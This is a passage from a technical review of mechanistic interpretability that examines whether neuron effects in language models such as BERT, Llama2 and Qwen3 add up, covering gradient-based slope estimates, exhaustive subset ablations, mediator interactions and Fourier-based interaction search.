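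The researchers point to the limited precision of the 16-bit numbers they used to store the gradients. If the probabilities were also in a standard 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.8 would be about 0.0005 apart, and most single-neuron effects in Llama2-7B would be lost to rounding. The evidence for linearity is therefore better for influential neurons than for typical ones.

Even if the output changed linearly with each neuron's activation, the neurons' effects might not add up, as in the product model. The single-neuron experiments leave the rest of the model's state as the prompt produced it, so they cannot show whether one neuron's slope depends on another's activation.

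### Positive and negative neurons

Zhao and colleagues call a neuron positive if its NEG is above zero and negative if it is below. The two kinds are almost equally common, at 50.2% positive and 49.8% negative in BERT-base, and 46.0% and 45.9% in Llama2-7B, where the remaining 8% or so have no measurable NEG. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the sign of each neuron's NEG should determine whether to raise or lower its activation when strengthening or suppressing an answer. To strengthen a fact, Dai and colleagues had instead doubled the activations of all its knowledge neurons.

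In the BERT models, the slopes are generally larger in later layers. In Llama2, their average size peaks in the middle layers, declines, and rises again in the last few. When the researchers sorted all neurons by slope size and added up the sizes, the total kept rising until they had included every neuron. They found no small group of neurons that held all the influence.

From this they developed the dynamic knowledge store hypothesis, which holds that the model's answer reflects a balance among many positive and negative neurons, and that a fact does not depend on a few fixed ones. On this view, different patterns of activation can produce the same probability. For example, someone could raise the activations of positive and negative neurons together so that their effects cancel.

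The wide spread of slopes is evidence against the idea that only four or five neurons can affect a fact. But the cumulative curve adds up the effects of single neurons, so it doesn't measure how much of the output a group of neurons controls jointly. The suggestion that opposing changes cancel also depends on each neuron keeping its slope while the others change. This may hold for small changes, but it needs a test on groups of neurons.

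### NeurGrad

The researchers needed a faster way to obtain slopes for entire models. NeurGrad, their estimate, combines the backpropagated gradient $g$ with the sign of the neuron's activation $a$. Zhao and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, as $-\operatorname{sign}(a)\,g$, but their reported results fit better without it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{NEG}} = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,g.$$

The sign is 1 for a positive activation and −1 for a negative one. The rare neurons with an activation of exactly zero get an estimate of zero.

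Zhao and colleagues checked the estimate by measuring the NEGs of 100 random neurons on each of 1,000 prompts, with shifts of up to ±2. They then correlated these measured slopes with three kinds of estimate.

| Model | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Llama2-13B | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
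| Llama2-70B | −0.04 | not measured | 0.78 |

NeurGrad takes about as long to compute as a plain gradient. 趙 and colleagues timed the methods on one neuron for each of 1,000 prompts. NeurGrad took 1.04 times as long as the gradient in both BERT-base and Llama2-7B, while integrated gradients took 26 times as long in BERT-base and 134 times as long in Llama2-7B. On Llama2-70B, integrated gradients needed more memory than the researchers had.

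The accuracy figures also changed between versions. The Japanese paper gives a correlation of 0.81 for NeurGrad in Llama2-7B and 1.00 in Llama2-70B, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the table. Its appendix lists the correlations for all six models again, but as the shares of linear neurons. These values contradict the shares in the main text, so the appendix probably contains a copying error.

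A correlation across many neurons depends mainly on the few with large slopes, so the correlations for random Llama2 neurons can be high even if noise hides most of the neurons' effects. NeurGrad could predict the large slopes well and still be unreliable for the many neurons whose slopes are close to zero.

### Why the sign factor is puzzling

Zhao and colleagues define the NEG as a fitted slope and also describe it as the partial derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, which is what backpropagation computes. For small shifts in activation, the measured slope should therefore equal the plain gradient, without any sign factor. In BERT-base, however, the plain gradient has a correlation of −0.89 with the NEG, so it has the wrong sign for most of the influential neurons.

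Curvature is an unlikely explanation. The fitted lines are nearly straight within ±2, and symmetric shifts cancel simple curvature. A more complicated curve could reverse the slope for some neurons, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen exactly when the activation is negative.

The sign of the activations may explain the differences between models. In BERT-base, the average activation is −0.04 and the minimum is −0.17, so most activations are probably slightly negative. In Llama2-7B, activations can be strongly positive or negative and average about zero. If the NEG equals the gradient for positive activations and minus the gradient for negative ones, the plain gradient should correlate strongly and negatively with the NEG in BERT-base and hardly at all in Llama2-7B, as it does in the table.

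This would happen if a positive shift increased the size of an activation instead of its value. A shift of 0.5 would then move an activation of 0.3 to 0.8, but an activation of −0.3 to −0.8. In general, $a$ would become $a + \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\delta$, and by the chain rule the slope with respect to $\delta$ would be

$$\frac{dP}{d\delta} = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a} = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,g,$$

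which is the NeurGrad formula without the minus sign. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation too. In Dai and colleagues' version, the score multiplies an average gradient by the activation, so it also reverses the gradient's sign when the activation is negative. These scores correlate positively with the NEG in every model tested.

But this explanation is only an inference from the reported correlations. The paper does not make clear how the researchers applied the shifts, and a sign error in the analysis could produce the same numbers.

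The English paper, the technical report and the Japanese paper all print the formula with a minus sign, but the reported numbers fit the formula better without it. For a negative activation, $-\operatorname{sign}(a)\,g$ equals the plain gradient. Most activations in BERT-base are negative, so if the printed formula were accurate, the plain gradient would correlate positively with the NEG in that model, but the reported correlation is −0.89.

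Zhang and Wang's experiments on Pythia also provide independent evidence that ordinary shifts need no sign correction. The plain gradient predicted the effects of patching single neurons with a median error of 4% to 6%. Like BERT, Pythia has ungated feed-forward layers. If its neurons needed the sign factor, the plain gradient would have had the wrong sign for every neuron with a negative activation, and the errors could not have been this small.

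Anyone who uses NeurGrad to steer a model needs to know whether it measures changes in an activation's size or in its signed value. If it measures changes in size, it gives the right direction for scaling activations up or down, as Dai and colleagues did, but adding a positive amount to a negative activation would have the opposite effect from the one predicted. Researchers could not detect this mistake from the nearly equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, because reversing the signs of a large, balanced set of slopes barely changes the split.

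The linearity results do not depend on the answer, because reversing the direction of the shifts for some neurons changes the signs of their slopes but not how straight their lines are.

### Shifting thousands of neurons together

Zhao and colleagues then tested groups of up to 4,096 randomly chosen neurons, which is 11% of the neurons in BERT-base and 1.2% of those in Llama2-7B. They changed all the neurons in a group together and compared the resulting change in the output with the neurons' accumulated NEGs, which they estimated with NeurGrad.

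The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was at least 0.7 with shifts of up to 0.5. With shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base and above 0.5 in Llama2-7B, even for 4,096 neurons. It generally fell with wider shift ranges and more neurons. The sum of the individual neurons' slopes therefore partly predicts their joint effect, but in Llama2-7B a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation in the output unexplained.

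Additivity requires more than a high correlation between predicted and actual changes. Suppose the predicted changes for three groups are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the actual changes are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The correlation is exactly 1, although each group has half the effect that additivity predicts. The correlation would also be 1 if every actual change were 0.05 below its prediction, but the first two groups would then lower the probability instead of raising it. A test of additivity would have to compare the sizes and signs of the predicted and actual changes directly.

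Additivity predicts impossible changes in probability for some groups of neurons in BERT-base. The absolute gradients of all its neurons add up to 129.70, so those of a random 11% should add up to about 14. If an experimenter shifted each neuron in this group by only 0.1 in the direction that makes the right answer more probable, the predicted rise in probability would be about 1.4. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, and the limit is lower here because the model already prefers the right answer. If the experimenter ignored the signs of the gradients, positive and negative predictions would largely cancel and the total could be possible. But additivity has to hold for every group, and it fails for many groups of BERT neurons even at these small shifts.

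That failure could come entirely from converting logits to probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one has a probability of 0.80, and shifting up any one of 100 neurons adds 0.02 to the right answer's logit.

| Change in the right answer's logit | Sum of single changes in probability | Actual joint change |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron adds 0.02 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Each neuron subtracts 0.02 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

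The neurons' effects on the logit are exactly additive, but the joint rise in probability is about half the predicted rise, and the joint fall is 40% larger than predicted. The same group would appear redundant when the probability rises and mutually reinforcing when it falls. Repeating the test using logits instead of probabilities would show how much of the discrepancy arises before logits are converted to probabilities.

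A high correlation can also reflect differences between prompts. The same change in logits moves the probability more when the model is less certain, so predicted and actual changes would both be larger on prompts where the model is uncertain. Pooling these with prompts where the model is confident raises the correlation, even if the sum of slopes is a poor predictor of how groups of neurons differ in their effects on any one prompt.

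The test is also limited because it selects neurons at random. Researchers usually prune, edit or steer neurons that they have selected by score, and these may depend on one another more than random ones do. A random sample is also unlikely to include both neurons of a given redundant pair. For a sample of 4,096 neurons, the chance is about 1 in 7,400 in Llama2-7B and about 1 in 81 in BERT-base. The test could therefore succeed even if the model contained many strongly interacting pairs, as long as most pairs did not interact.

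The weaker correlations do not prove that neurons interact, either, because a prediction can also fail if NeurGrad misestimates the slopes, if single neurons have nonlinear effects, or if numerical noise hides small changes. In Llama2-7B, the average slope is so small that shifting even 4,096 neurons by 2 each in their favourable directions would have a predicted joint effect of only about 0.01. The upper limit on probability is therefore unlikely to explain the lower correlation in this model, but the other explanations remain possible. Measuring every neuron's slope directly would remove the error from NeurGrad, and adding up the neurons' measured effects at the shifts actually used would also account for each neuron's nonlinearity.

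### Local linearity

Zhao and colleagues propose that local linearity explains their results: near the state a prompt produces, the model's output is approximately a linear function of its neurons' activations. If so, a small change to one neuron's activation changes the output in proportion, and the effects of small changes to several neurons add up.

Any smooth function is approximately linear at a small enough scale. The experiments estimate how far this approximation extends. For single neurons in BERT-base, it often extends well beyond their usual activations. A shift of −2 takes a typical neuron's activation to about −2.04, whereas the minimum activations recorded on these prompts averaged no lower than −0.17.

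The range for single neurons does not determine the range for groups. If one neuron shifts by 2, the model's state moves a distance of 2 in activation space. If 4,096 neurons each shift by 0.5, it moves $0.5\sqrt{4096} = 32$. Cross terms between neurons can also become important. If the model is only locally linear, we would therefore expect the decline that Zhao and colleagues found as they shifted more neurons by larger amounts. Local linearity is also consistent with the decline in correlation over wider ranges for single neurons with large gradients.

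Local linearity does not explain some other observations. Random neurons in Llama2 looked less linear over small ranges, the opposite of what it predicts, though noise could account for this. Local linearity also gives no specific reason why Qwen2.5-7B had far fewer linear neurons than the other models. It makes the sign factor in NeurGrad harder to understand, because in a locally linear model an ordinary shift has exactly the slope that backpropagation computes.

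The version that Zhao and colleagues published at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics calls the relationship between activations and outputs "global" because it covers neurons throughout the model, whereas earlier research covered a few influential ones. The word does not mean that the slopes hold for changes of any size. Large changes may even depend on different neurons. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports that some neurons with strong control over a model's behaviour have gradients close to zero, so a ranking by local slope misses them.

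## Measuring interactions by changing pairs and groups of neurons

Measuring each neuron's effect on its own, as well as the joint effects, tests additivity more directly than Zhao and colleagues' sums of estimated slopes. This takes so many runs that researchers have done it thoroughly only for small groups of neurons.

### Setting up the measurement

A result holds only for the neurons tested, the output measure tracked and the values used to replace the activations. Experimenters can use replacements other than zeros, averages and values from other prompts. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), for example, studies models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additions to the original weights. Its measure for pairs resets neurons to their weights before fine-tuning, so it tests how the changes from fine-tuning interact.

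In an early example, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and ablated the 20 units of its first hidden layer, singly and in pairs. They looked for pairs whose joint effect on accuracy exceeded the sum of the single effects, and took these as signs of redundancy. With one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after either unit was ablated alone, but not after both were. Ablating two other units together improved the recognition of fives by 5.16 percentage points, whereas the improvements from ablating each alone added up to only 3.59. However, accuracy changes only when the network's top answer changes, so some of these interactions could have appeared even if the units' effects on the network's output scores were additive.

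Numerical noise affects interactions more than single effects. Written in terms of the outputs themselves, the interaction of a pair is

$$I(1,2) = m(1) + m(2) - m(1,2) - m(\varnothing),$$

where $m(S)$ is the output measure after the experimenter changes the neurons in $S$, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value in the unmodified model. If each output has an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, the interaction has an error of $2\sigma$. A single effect compares only two outputs and has an error of $1.4\sigma$. The interaction term for $k$ neurons combines $2^k$ outputs, so its error is $2^{k/2}\sigma$, or $64\sigma$ for twelve neurons.

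These errors come mainly from rounding. The same prompt can give slightly different logits when the computer processes it in a batch of a different size, because batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. An experimenter can repeat some measurements under different conditions, see how much the results vary, and count only interactions that are clearly larger than that variation.

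With more than two neurons, it helps to summarise how well the sums predict the joint effects. Let $A(S)$ be the sum of the single effects of the neurons in $S$, and $\Delta(S)$ their measured joint effect. The best-fitting line through the origin has the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_S \Delta(S)\,A(S)}{\sum_S A(S)^2}.$$

The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in joint effects that the line accounts for. Both the slope and $R^2$ are necessary. If every tested group of six neurons has exactly 80% of the predicted effect, $R^2$ is 1 but the slope is 0.8. A slope of 1 with a low $R^2$ means the sums are about right on average but wrong for many groups.

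### The number of runs

A set of $n$ neurons contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - 1$ non-empty groups. Twelve neurons have 66 pairs and 4,095 groups, few enough to test them all. Twenty neurons have 190 pairs but more than a million groups. At 100 runs per second, testing all 62 billion pairs in Llama2-7B on one prompt would take about 20 years.

Testing a random sample of groups takes less computation than testing them all. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does this in small digit-recognition networks, switching off sampled groups of hidden neurons and averaging each neuron's contribution over them. Like a Shapley value, the average includes a share of the neuron's interactions but does not show which other neurons take part. An experimenter can find out by choosing a few neurons and testing every group of them.

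### Every subset of twelve neurons

Ömer Tekin Yavuz took this approach in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. The paper builds on a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, that used a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B normally answers with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The demonstration showed that the group mattered, but not how many of the 18 neurons were necessary or whether their individual effects summed to the group's effect.

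Yavuz did not test those neurons, but measured the effect of changing every subset of neurons within groups of twelve in smaller models. To choose a group, Yavuz estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, then measured the actual effects of changing many neurons one at a time. The group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so it could include some that had weak effects alone. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt and measured the effect on the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one alternative.

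In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing one of two lettered options. Zeroing the twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. The joint effects of the subsets closely matched the sums, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00. No pair had a detectable interaction. The same neuron had the largest single effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

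These neurons probably carried little information about any particular capital. Their activations were almost the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53, and replacing them with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Zeroing them seems to have removed a nearly constant signal that the model depends on to answer in this format. A group's effects can therefore be perfectly additive even if none of its neurons carries information about the specific answer.

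The second experiment used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to his father's killer. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and kept those that each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 logit. Yavuz then replaced the twelve neurons' activations with those from the first half of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), whose answer is "Simba". In most chains, this made the logit of the intermediate name exceed that of the right answer to the full question. Patching twelve random neurons never had this effect.

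| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| $R^2$ of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a detectable interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
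| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The sums still predict the joint effects fairly well, but the joint effects are on average about a fifth smaller. The change in output was much larger here than in the first experiment and usually exceeded the whole margin. That may explain part of the difference, because interactions between two neurons grow faster than their single effects as the changes get larger. The estimates are also uncertain, and for Gemma-3-1B the 95% interval for $R^2$ runs from 0.58 to 0.92.

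### How undetected interactions add up

The test could miss small interactions, which may explain why it found hardly any between pairs even though groups fall so far short of the sum. To be detected, an interaction had to exceed both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the noise. Yavuz ran these models in a 16-bit number format, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and measured noise of 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. The threshold was therefore at least 0.375 logits, and at least 1.5 in the noisiest model.

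Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 logit when patched alone, and every pair has an interaction of −0.07. No single pair comes close to the threshold.

| Neurons patched | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 6.00 | 4.95 | 17.5% |
| 12 | 12.00 | 7.38 | 38.5% |

The shortfall grows because a group of six contains 15 pairs and a group of twelve contains 66. Fitting a line to all the subsets in this example gives a slope of 0.79 and an $R^2$ of 0.89, close to the measured values. The slope mainly reflects groups of about seven neurons, since most subsets are medium-sized and larger sums have more weight in the fit. The shortfall for the full group can be much larger than the slope suggests.

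Many small interactions of the same sign could therefore account for the results, although the data do not prove that they do. The few detectable pairs are unlikely to be the main cause. A single pair with an interaction of −0.5 would lower the average joint effect by only 0.125 logits in this example, because only a quarter of the subsets contain both neurons. Interactions among three or more neurons may also contribute.

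An experimenter can look for such small, widespread interactions by fitting one common term to many groups instead of testing each pair. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) does something similar with attention heads. It first predicts the effect of ablating heads from the number ablated in each of several known groups, assuming that the groups don't interact. This additive model had an $R^2$ of 0.75 on held-out ablations. Adding a term for the product of the numbers ablated in two groups improved the predictions. This term describes how the two groups interact but doesn't identify which pairs of heads interact.

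The sign of the departure can differ too. In one group of eleven attention heads, Gong and colleagues found a joint effect almost twice the sum of the single effects, while a random set of the same size was roughly additive. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested 105 pairs of feed-forward neurons with measurable single effects in four models. In Qwen3-4B, the departure from additivity averaged 2.2% of the joint effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, departures were about four times as large for pairs across layers as for pairs within a layer.

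Averages can hide rare but extreme interactions. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) gives an example from SmolLM2-1.7B, using rows of a feed-forward layer's weights rather than neurons in the sense used here. Ablating one row raised the loss by 287% and ablating another raised it by 2.2%, but ablating both left the model essentially intact. The second row therefore does serious damage only when the first is missing. Other pairs in the study interacted in the opposite direction, even within the same layer.

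### Alternative groups and other prompts

Yavuz also tested whether different neurons could produce the same change. The full group flipped the answer in 28 chains. In 17 of these, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and could each flip the answer alone. Anyone who found one sufficient subset in these 17 chains would be wrong to treat it as the only one.

Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons can each be enough to flip the answer even if the neurons don't interact. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits and patching each of eight neurons lowers the lead by 1. Patching any four flips the answer, and so does patching the other four. But if no neuron raises the lead when patched, additive effects allow two such subsets only if patching the whole group lowers the lead by more than twice its original size.

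The results also suggest some redundancy. On the seven chains that all three models solved, the median effect of the full group in Gemma-3-1B was 1.80 times the margin, so at most three of the seven effects exceeded twice the margin. Yet five of these chains had two disjoint subsets that each flipped the answer. In at least two chains, therefore, the subsets' separate effects added up to more than the effect of the full group. Unless other neurons in the group counteracted them, the two subsets must partly duplicate each other's effect.

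Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 logits but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This makes sense because a small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the chains with small margins may differ in other ways.

The effects carried over to rephrased questions. When Yavuz ranked the 4,095 subsets by effect, the rankings for two wordings of the same chain had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98. This is weaker confirmation than the number of subsets suggests, because if effects are roughly additive, the effects of the twelve individual neurons determine most of the ranking. Subsets with more neurons would also tend to rank higher whatever the wording.

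Patching the full group of neurons had much less effect on other chains, where it changed the margin by only 0.09 to 0.18 times its original size, compared with about 1.5 to 1.9 times on the group's own chain. But the neurons carried more than the intermediate answer. Giving them activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92%, although those activations contained nothing about the right intermediate answer. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the alternative.

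All these results depend on which twelve neurons Yavuz selected. The selection favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The models had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz did not test neurons at earlier token positions.

### Interaction with the rest of the model

Patching even a single component can involve an interaction, because the patch's effect may depend on the unpatched parts of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure this interaction by treating everything that bypasses the component as a second component. For an attention head, the bypass is the other heads in its layer and the residual stream that runs past it.

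Let $f(r, m)$ be the output measure, where $r$ specifies which prompt the model runs on and $m$ specifies which prompt the component's activation comes from, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the component in a clean run has the effect $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$. Restoring it in a corrupted run has the effect $f(0,1) - f(0,0)$. The interaction, $\mathrm{INT}$, is the first effect minus the second. A researcher who only corrupts the component in clean runs therefore measures its effect in the corrupted setting plus the interaction, and can't separate the two. The formula for $\mathrm{INT}$ is the two-neuron formula that uses signed changes, with the bypass in place of one neuron. Its sign is the opposite of that of $I(1,2)$ above, which counts drops as positive.

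Vaidvanathan and colleagues show when the interaction vanishes. If $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in the bypass, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if later layers respond to the two changes additively, and in particular if they are linear over this range. Otherwise, its largest possible size depends on how far each of the two moves and on how strongly the later layers curve.

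To check this, they gradually moved the activation of each of six attention heads in GPT-2 Small from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew approximately in proportion to the distance. If the component and the bypass both move half as far and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to a quarter.

For a single neuron, making the change in activation small does not by itself make the interaction negligible relative to the neuron's own effect. If the activation changes by a small amount $\delta$, the neuron's effects in the clean and corrupted runs are about $g_{\text{clean}}\,\delta$ and $g_{\text{corrupted}}\,\delta$, where $g$ is its gradient in each run. The interaction is the difference between these effects, about $(g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}})\,\delta$, so it shrinks at the same rate as they do. Its relative size depends on how much the neuron's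 gradient differs between the runs.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested attention heads rather than individual neurons. They ranked all heads in GPT-2 Small by their effects in clean runs and again by their effects in corrupted runs, and found that how closely the two rankings agreed depended on the prompts. The correlation was 0.996 in a task where the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. In a task with two names, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt changed all the names and repeated none. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with all names changed was 0.15.

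Each measurement can miss heads that the other detects. One head in GPT-2 Small copies the correct name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the difference between the two names' logits by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. Another head helps the model use the fact that one name is repeated. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by 1.08, but restoring it in the corrupted run had almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name for the other heads to use.

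The researchers also split the joint effects of groups into single effects and interactions, as in the Möbius transform, counting drops as positive. Their strongest example compares the 26 heads of a known circuit for this task with the other 118 heads of GPT-2 Small.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

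The separate drops add up to 6.19, so the interaction is about −2.5. Ablating every head causes a smaller drop than ablating only the circuit. The other heads help while the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Scores measured in the intact model cannot show this reversal.

They also tested whole feed-forward layers, which come closer to neurons. GPT-2 Small completed sentences about an event that began in one year and ended in a later one. Ablating the second feed-forward layer lowered the output measure by 0.37, ablating the third lowered it by 0.52, and ablating both lowered it by 1.11. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects (0.89), which suggests that the layers partly do the same job. The first feed-forward layer had negative interactions with each of the next three (the joint effect was smaller than the sum), as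 we would expect if those layers depend on its output. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so these results do not show which neurons interact.

Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on small transformers that the program Tracr builds from written instructions. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so changing one variable usually does not alter how later steps use another. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on trained ones, where interactions are common.

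### Searching for a few large interactions

When a set is too large to test every subset, researchers can try to find its largest interactions from a limited number of ablations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this with the words or sentences of a prompt. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" express praise only together, so scoring each word separately is misleading.

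The method represents the output $f(S)$, after the experimenter ablates the set $S$, as a sum with one coefficient for every possible group $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

This is a Fourier transform. For two components, $F(\{1,2\})$ is a quarter of their interaction. With more components, it is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over all on and off combinations of the others.

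SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve small groups, usually of fewer than five members. It finds them as follows:

1. The method chooses ablations that sort the coefficients into 256 bins, so that a short calculation gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements after switching certain components from on to off, or from off to on, in every ablation. A coefficient changes sign if this affects an odd number of its group's members. For the group {2, 5}, switching component 2 changes the sign, but switching both 2 and 5 does not.
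3. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as a series of yes-or-no answers can identify an object. An error-correcting code determines which components to switch, so the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of components.
4. The method subtracts the coefficients that it has found, which may leave other large ones alone in their bins, and continues until it finds no more.

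With the settings Kang and colleagues used and three separate sets of bins, analysing 1,000 components takes about 38,000 runs. These components form 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five. SPEX predicted the outputs for new combinations of masked words up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten by also assuming that when a group has a large interaction, its smaller subgroups tend to have large coefficients too. They tested this assumption on 20 examples from each of two tasks. For the groups with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the subgroups with one fewer member also had coefficients among the largest. Their method ablates random sets, fits a series of small decision trees to the results, and extracts the coefficients from the trees, which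 build larger interactions out of smaller ones.

This can fail if the output depends on a combination of components but not on each component separately. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly one of two components is on, each component's average effect is zero and only the pair has a large coefficient. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the decision trees do worse when interactions lack the assumed hierarchy.

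Random ablations reveal redundancy better than ablating one component at a time. If either of two neurons is enough, the output depends on each neuron in the half of random ablations that switch off the other, so each has an average effect of 0.5. With ten interchangeable neurons, the average falls to 0.002, and even this method may miss them. The averages are also measured with about half of the tested components missing, and the model may behave quite differently in that state than when it is intact.

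Butler and colleagues have applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed heads in groups of three layers and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. When they took interactions into account in choosing which heads to remove, the pruned models were more accurate than when they used an additive model. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), by Butler, Kang and colleagues, reports that heads in the early layers contribute mostly independently, while interactions matter more in later layers and occur mainly within the same layer. Heads in the same layer do not change one another's outputs, so these interactions must arise in later steps. Some may come from using accuracy as the output measure.

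These publications cover parts of prompts, training examples and attention heads, but not individual feed-forward neurons. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX's creators tested it on only a handful of datasets. For one, they compared its results with passages people marked as relevant. Such markings can show that a word or sentence matters, but not whether SPEX correctly identified how it interacts with the others.

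Neurons may not fit the method's assumption that only a few coefficients matter. That count includes the coefficients for single neurons, and Zhao and colleagues found that influence was spread over nearly all the neurons of a model. If thousands of neurons in a single layer have small but real effects, most of the 256 bins will contain many coefficients of similar size, and the method cannot separate them. Searching only a few hundred neurons with high individual scores would make the method more practical, but could miss neurons whose effects appear only in combination.

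## Groups chosen from single-neuron scores, and the backups they miss

Researchers usually score neurons one at a time to choose a group. They keep the highest-scoring neurons and treat them as a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour. They can test the group by ablating everything outside it and, separately, by ablating the group itself.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues express the results of these tests as two fractions. Let $m(C)$ be the average output measure when only the neurons in $C$ compute their activations as usual and every other neuron stays at its dataset average. $M$ stands for all neurons, $\bar{C}$ for those outside the circuit and $\varnothing$ for none, so $m(M)$ is the intact model's value. Then

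$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad K(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness, $F$, is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works. Completeness, $K$, is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

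If the neurons' effects are additive, the two fractions sum to 1 for any group. More generally, with $D$ for the drop caused by an ablation,

$$F(C) + K(C) = 1 + \frac{D(M) - D(C) - D(\bar{C})}{D(M)}.$$

The numerator on the right is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the neurons. The earlier toy models show what happens when a circuit contains only neuron 1 and leaves out neuron 2.

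| Toy model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When an output depends on the product of two neurons' activations, a group containing only one of them gets a perfect completeness score, because ablating that neuron destroys the output. The faithfulness test detects the missing neuron. When two neurons are redundant, a group containing only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score, and it takes the completeness test to detect the missing backup.

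The circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, described earlier, is a real example. By the formulas above, the drops measured there give it a faithfulness of 0.61 and a completeness of −0.29. These sum to 0.32, but would sum to 1 if contributions were additive.

A sum close to 1 is weaker evidence, because it covers only one division of the neurons into two groups and doesn't measure interactions within either group. Interactions of opposite sign on different prompts can also cancel, because $m$ is an average over prompts.

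### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

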